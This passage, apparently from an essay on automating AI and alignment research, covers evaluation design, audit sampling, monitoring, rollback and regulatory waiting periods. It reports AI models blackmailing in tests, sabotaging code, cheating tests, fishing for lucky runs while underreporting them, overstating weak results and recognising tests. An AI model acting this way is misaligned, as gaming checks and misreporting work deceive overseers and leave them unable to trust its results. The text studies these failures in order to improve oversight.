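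Production models show the same difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received that training. Opus 4.5 scored zero on the test, but even so, Kutasov and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out harmful behavior in other scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) later described four more kinds of failure in frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

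In December 2026, Lindsey wrote on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The team studies the models closely, but this is a general judgment rather than a measured rate. It is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that only some training carried over. Still, it is a good reason to assume a safety gain is narrow until someone has tested it in other contexts.

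### What would count as good evidence

Suppose a coding agent hides a failed test from its user in 1 task out of 100, and a proposer claims to have made a more honest version that does so in 1 out of 1,000. Before the search begins, the developers should write down what counts as hiding a failure, how often they would tolerate it, and how much loss of coding ability or helpfulness they would accept.

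After the search, the developers could give each version 1,500 fresh tasks. If the claim is true, they should see about 15 failures from the old version and one or two from the new one. The tasks should come from records of real work, not from the program that generated scenarios during the search. Such tasks are closer to the agent's conditions of use and give it fewer clues that it is being tested. The developers could also make some tasks look more artificial than others. If the new version is honest mainly in the artificial ones, it has probably learned to recognize tests.

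The judge should be a different model from the one used in the search, or preferably a program that compares the agent's report with the test results. The developers could plant some hidden failures to measure how many the judge misses. They should also look for related dishonesty that the training did not mention, such as claiming to have read a file that the agent never opened. If the agent improved there too, that would suggest a broader change. Otherwise, the developers could claim an improvement only on hidden test failures. They would have to repeat the main checks after any substantial further training.

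A change that passes all of this could still cause failures too rare to show up in 1,500 tasks. Monitoring the agent after release can help, because it covers real conditions of use and far more tasks. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks would probably not appear in the test, but would occur about 100 times in a million real tasks. The developers would learn of it only after it had affected users, and only if their monitor could detect it.

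## What people still have to decide and check

Before anyone could trust the more honest coding agent, somebody had to define a hidden failure, keep the fresh tasks away from the search, check the judge's verdicts, decide whether to release the new version, and monitor it in use. Software can do much of each job, but each also needs a person who is responsible for it. Different things go wrong depending on which job lacks that person.

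### Choosing what to measure

Agents can already build a test from start to finish. In AutoBenchmark, Li and colleagues had an agent running on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 create benchmarks for other research agents. The agent chose how to measure an ability, wrote ten tasks with a grader and reference solutions, and ran several models on them. It then revised the benchmark over ten rounds to make it harder.

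Low scores don't prove that a benchmark is good, because an impossible task or a broken grader produces them too. The system therefore ran the agent's reference solutions first and sent the benchmark back for repair if those solutions scored below 0.9. AI judges then checked whether the benchmark measured the intended ability, whether it was correct, feasible and useful, and whether it was good enough overall. A version that failed any of these checks could not become the basis for the next round.

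Li and colleagues varied how much direction people gave the agent. The table shows results for Rebuttal Bench, which tests whether a model can tell if an author's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism. Lower scores mean a harder benchmark.

| Human direction | Muse Spark 1.1 | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the agent chose its own subject) | 90 | 80 | 98.0 |
| One sentence | 84.4 | 81 | 83.1 |
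| Detailed instructions and selected sources | 43.5 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

The comparison is fairer on Nvidia's Nemotron and Claude Opus 5, because the agent never saw their scores. A one-sentence instruction made no real difference to Nemotron's score, while detailed direction halved it. The benchmark produced with detailed direction also passed all five checks.

The comparison has weaknesses. The first row comes from a single run on a different benchmark from the other two. Ten tasks are very few. The judges ran on the same model as the agent that wrote the tasks, so they may have overlooked the same faults. On another benchmark, about avoiding research ideas that have already failed, detailed direction lowered Opus 5's score only from 90.7 to 84.4.

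People also helped once the work was under way. A benchmark of silent training bugs was still too easy after five rounds, so Li and colleagues split the run into two copies. The agent continued alone in one, while in the other a person told it to give the solvers a job lasting several hours, to use complete source files instead of excerpts, and to grade repaired code by how it behaved. This advice didn't change what the benchmark was meant to measure. Nemotron scored 83.8 on the best benchmark the agent made alone and 48.8 on the best it made with the advice.

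Agents may soon need less of this help. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared AI models' work with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Hall and Myers also cite analyses in which AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds an expert baseline.

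But part of the choice is a value judgment, which skill can't settle. Suppose a change makes a model more accurate in English and less accurate in Spanish. An agent can measure both effects, but no measurement determines how much accuracy in Spanish is worth giving up for a gain in English. If nobody takes responsibility for that choice, the loop will optimize whatever average somebody happened to write into the score.

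### Keeping the tests outside the proposer's control

Computers can enforce most of this separation. A grader can run on a machine that the proposer can't reach, and a program can seal the test data, limit feedback and record every access. For example, before the agent starts, AutoBenchmark computes a digital fingerprint of each source file people supply and makes a read-only copy, so any later change is easy to detect.

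Keeping the test independent of the proposer is harder when the proposer has a good reason to want the test changed. Suppose an agent correctly reports that the grader rejects right answers if they end in a full stop. Leaving the bug in place penalises models for correct answers, but letting the agent fix it gives the agent access to its own test. Someone independent should fix the grader, then rescore both the old and new versions. If the fix alone raises the old version's score from 70% to 73%, a new version that also scores 73% shows no improvement on this test.

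When nobody is responsible for the test, exceptions like this can accumulate until the proposer controls the test in practice. The risk grows if agents also invent the metrics. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that people currently write most alignment metrics and agents optimize against them. If agents write the metrics too, a subtle flaw in one will affect every later study that optimizes for that metric.

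### Auditing a sample

Someone also has to examine the work behind the scores. In InnovationEval, a test from the research organisation Epoch AI, agents try to match a recent invention they have never seen. The invention was SDPO, a training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of processor time to develop a training method that beat a strong baseline.

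Fable 5's method brought no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it slowed training, and when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and excluded illegitimate gains, the figure fell to 15%.

Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that a lucky one would raise the score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report did not mention them. The researchers had to check every result themselves.

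The test covered one invention, and stronger models have since appeared. GPT-6 Astra scored higher, though it seems to have known SDPO from its training data. Researchers mostly publish their successes, so SDPO is also a demanding comparison, and many human teams with the same 3,000 hours might have fallen short too. The misleading reports are probably the more important finding for anyone running a research loop.

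People can't check every result when a loop produces thousands, so they have to take a sample. If a share *p* of the results are bad and reviewers examine *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one bad result is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*,

provided that the reviewers recognise every bad result they examine. In the study of ten alignment failures, a monitor flagged 2.4% of the methods for cheating. At that rate, 100 random checks will find at least one case with a probability of 91%. If only 0.1% of results are bad, the same 100 checks will find one less than 10% of the time, and it would take about 3,000 checks to raise that to 95%.

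Reviewers also miss some bad results. If they recognise one only half the time, *p* in the formula becomes *p*/2, and the 91% falls to 70%.

A purely random sample doesn't account for how much harm each change could do. Suppose a loop accepts 1,000 changes, and 20 of them affect something where a mistake could be dangerous, such as the model's permissions or its safety training. A random sample of 100 will include about two of those 20. The reviewers could instead check all 20 and spend their other 80 checks on a random sample of the rest. If 2.4% of the rest are bad, the chance of finding at least one bad change among them falls only from 91% to 86%.

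In general, reviewers should multiply the chance that a result is bad by the harm it would do. A 5% chance of wasting one day's work is an average loss of 0.05 days, while a 0.1% chance of wasting 1,000 days is an average loss of one day. The second risk therefore deserves attention first, even though it is 50 times less likely.

Some checks should still be random. People can be wrong about which changes are dangerous, and an agent might learn to make the changes it proposes look harmless. Reviewers can also use a random sample to estimate how common bad results are, which they can't do with a selection of suspicious cases. They should draw the sample after the work is finished, so that the agent doesn't know while working which results they will examine.

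Reviewers need the records of the work as well as the final report. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems, points out that a paper can seem sound even if nobody ran its experiments as described. A monitor can direct reviewers to suspicious parts of a long record, but HackBench showed that it will miss some of them.

An audit achieves little unless someone has to act on its findings. One bad result in a small sample suggests that there are more, and other changes may already build on it. Someone needs the authority to stop the loop while reviewers look for other bad results and trace the changes that depend on them.

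### Authorizing adoption

A program can collect the evidence for a change and reject the change if it fails an agreed test. If a change is easy to check and undo, such as a faster kernel whose outputs must match a trusted reference, the program can reasonably make the whole decision. Other changes require a person to judge whether the gain will last.

METR had agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed error level as fast as possible. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while any apparent gains from two older models were just noise.

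METR then asked the contest's maintainer which changes were worth keeping. The maintainer would have accepted roughly 70% of the ideas, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. One rejected change froze part of the network once the error was within about 0.001 of the target. This saves time in the contest but is too specific to that target to be much use elsewhere. Li and colleagues observe that each such step looks like ordinary progress on its own, and METR needed the maintainer to identify the brittle gains.

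Somebody has to notice a problem the first time, but once an expert has explained the objection, a team can often turn it into a test. For example, rerunning each recipe with a slightly different target would probably expose many changes that suit only the original target.

Deciding whether to adopt a change is harder when the research has no single score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the results. They call this a shadow evaluation. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and a separate budget for processors. It could use the internet but could not look up the answers, because nobody had published them.

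The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken systems and ran hundreds of experiments with very little help, although nine of eleven colleagues asked beforehand had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. But the graders gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

The agents started with sensible ideas, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours. They then presented weak negative results as real findings. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. Both papers exceeded the page limit, which a simple program could have enforced. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

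AI reviewers identified many of the faults the human graders later raised. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. But it listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. One outside reviewing tool was much more lenient than the others, and both agents cited its favourable verdict in their final reports. Whoever authorizes a change should therefore decide in advance which reviews will count.

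Kirgis and colleagues can't tell how good the AI reviewers were, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. Giving the same reviewers the original human papers, as known-good cases, would help settle this. Two papers are also a tiny sample. The graders knew an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, so the papers' failures do not seem to have come from cheating.

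If nobody is responsible for deciding which changes to adopt, small losses can add up. Suppose a loop accepts any change that lowers a safety score by less than 0.5 points, and 20 changes each lower it by 0.3 points. The loop accepts all 20, and together they lower the score by 6 points. A program can easily compare each candidate with the original system as well as with the latest version. A person still has to decide how large a total loss is acceptable, and refuse further changes when the system reaches that limit.

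### Watching results and reversing changes

Software can monitor a new version in use and restore the old one when failures exceed a set level. Releasing the new version to a small share of users first can greatly reduce the damage. Suppose the new version fails badly once in 10,000 tasks, and people give the system a million tasks a day. The developers need to see ten failures before they recognise the problem, and then take a day to respond. The expected number of failures is those ten plus the ones that happen during that day.

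With a full release, that comes to 10 + 100, or 110. If only 1% of tasks go to the new version, it comes to 10 + 1, or 11, but the first ten failures take about ten days to appear instead of a few hours.

An alert is useless if nobody is responsible for responding to it. The old version may also be impossible to restore, because somebody deleted it or because other systems now depend on the new one. A team can easily check whether a reversal works by practising it before it needs one.

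Some effects of a change remain after it is reversed. If a faulty model has already written training data for its successor, restoring the old model doesn't remove the fault from the successor. Restoring it also doesn't recover confidential files that an agent has sent to a stranger. When the harm could be permanent, people have to rely much more on the checks they make before adopting a change.

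### How much of the judging agents can take over

Researchers disagree about how long people will need to do all this. The case for handing over more work is strongest where a program can grade the outcome. In the weak-to-strong experiment, ideas were scored automatically, so Wen, Leike and colleagues did not have to assess each one in advance. Their agents far outperformed the human-tuned methods.

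Agents also beat every human proposal in the comparison on seven alignment failures, although Chen and colleagues note that researchers at leading companies, with more time and resources, might have had stronger ideas. If people can turn more research problems into graded tasks, agents can put far more effort into them than any human team, and people could then concentrate on the graders. Such tasks might cover a lot of AI development, but Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended and how much consists of improving well-defined scores.

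InnovationEval had clear numerical scores, but the agents still made little progress and inflated their results. This is evidence against relying too heavily on such scores. They make research easier to check, but the agent may still be bad at doing it.

Bowkis and colleagues are more concerned with research that can't be judged by a score, which they call "hard to supervise". This work has no clear criteria for success, and people make systematic errors when judging it. For instance, to decide whether a powerful new model is safe, developers have to infer its future behavior from indirect evidence.

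Human reviewers will probably miss more errors in AI research than in human research. Training on human approval tends to leave the mistakes that people overlook, because reviewers penalise only the mistakes they notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as putting the purpose of a test into a file name that the model under test can read. Agents also produce so much work that reviewers may have to hurry.

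People can still catch many of the errors current models make, as Bowkis and colleagues accept. But bad behavior seems more common on harder tasks. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time.

Correct studies can still mislead if people combine them badly. Suppose ten studies each double the odds that a model is safe, starting from even odds. If the studies are independent, the odds rise to 1,024 to 1, so the chance that the model is unsafe is about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the studies provide no evidence. The chance that the model is unsafe is then about 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5%. This resembles the problem of correlated judges, but it can arise even if every reviewer works independently, because the shared mistake is in the studies.

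Human reviewers are also inconsistent. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees review the same papers, and Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If each committee accepts about a quarter of the papers, half of the disagreements are papers that only the first accepted. Those make up an eighth of all papers, so the second committee would reject half of what the first accepted. Reviewers with more time and expertise should do better, but a human verdict is still only one noisy piece of evidence.

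Science has made progress despite poor individual judgments because later work often corrects them. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether, until experiments and the theory of relativity led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues fear that corrections may come too late in alignment research, because a mistaken judgment could put a dangerous model into use before anyone discovers the error. Their concern applies less to research whose mistakes show up quickly and do little harm.

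In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests that people can extend their oversight by evaluating the process that produced a piece of work, as well as the work itself. Someone who can't check a textbook on string theory may still have good reason to trust it because of who wrote it and how. Scientists also rely on this kind of trust, since they usually have evidence that their colleagues are trying to do good research. That evidence is harder to get for AI agents, but researchers can look for it by studying how an agent's training generalises, or by examining its internal activity for signs of deception.

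Carlsmith would start by automating empirical research, where experiments can expose mistakes. Agents could use that research to improve methods for evaluating outputs and processes. Those methods would help with conceptual research, which people mostly have to evaluate by thinking about it. People could review the work as it appeared and intervene only when they found a problem, without having to approve every step.

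Evidence about the process can be very useful when the output is too hard to judge, but optimization can make that evidence unreliable too, as Google's accidental penalty on a model's reasoning showed. Bowkis and colleagues point out that good performance on easier tasks people can check may not carry over to harder tasks they can't, and that measuring whether it does requires some way to judge the harder tasks. Much of the disagreement depends on whether research on simpler problems can make it possible to predict when performance will carry over.

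Weston and Foerster (2025) question whether removing people should be the goal. They argue for "co-improvement", in which agents and human researchers get better by working together. According to Li and colleagues' summary, Weston and Foerster hold that this collaboration still gives the strongest and safest results.

AutoBenchmark supports the claim about strength, since an agent with detailed human direction did much better than the same agent alone. But Jason Weston also worked on that study, so it isn't independent support. Its experiments also didn't test whether collaboration is safer. Li and colleagues also expect the advantage of human direction to change as models improve. The argument for safety could hold even if that advantage disappears, because people who take part in the research can more easily notice when it goes wrong. But if agents do nearly all the work, people may not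 be involved enough to notice many problems.

### Outside evaluators and a waiting period

A company that evaluates its own model has commercial reasons to approve it. Outside evaluators can be more independent, but they usually need the company's permission to see or publish the most relevant evidence, as METR did at Anthropic. Epoch AI could run InnovationEval on its own, but such a test provides little evidence about research inside a company.

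In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it. He wants the law to require more, including outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of this wait internally.

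The length of the wait limits how much evidence a developer can collect. Suppose a new model spends the wait on work other than building models, and completes 50,000 monitored tasks a day. In 60 days it would complete three million tasks. If none revealed a serious failure, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about one in a million. In 14 days it would complete only 700,000, and the same result would put the rate below about four in a million. Both bounds rest on the same assumptions as any safety test that finds no failures, and the tasks must also resemble the work of building a model. The developer has to do this testing during the wait, because waiting alone provides no evidence.

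The main political objection is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, such as by supporting requirements that smaller competitors can't afford. Responding to Amodei's first essay on the subject, published in September, Karpf (2026) agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but argued that Anthropic was winning that race and should not set its pace. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also wanted regulation but did not want to leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the November proposal has had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

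These reasons justify care about who writes the rules, but they don't show that a waiting period would fail. The rule could hurt Anthropic more than its rivals, because it would apply first to whichever company had the strongest model. A lot depends on who decides that a model is "much stronger" and who chooses and pays the evaluators. If the developer does both, the evaluation will be little more independent than the developer's own.
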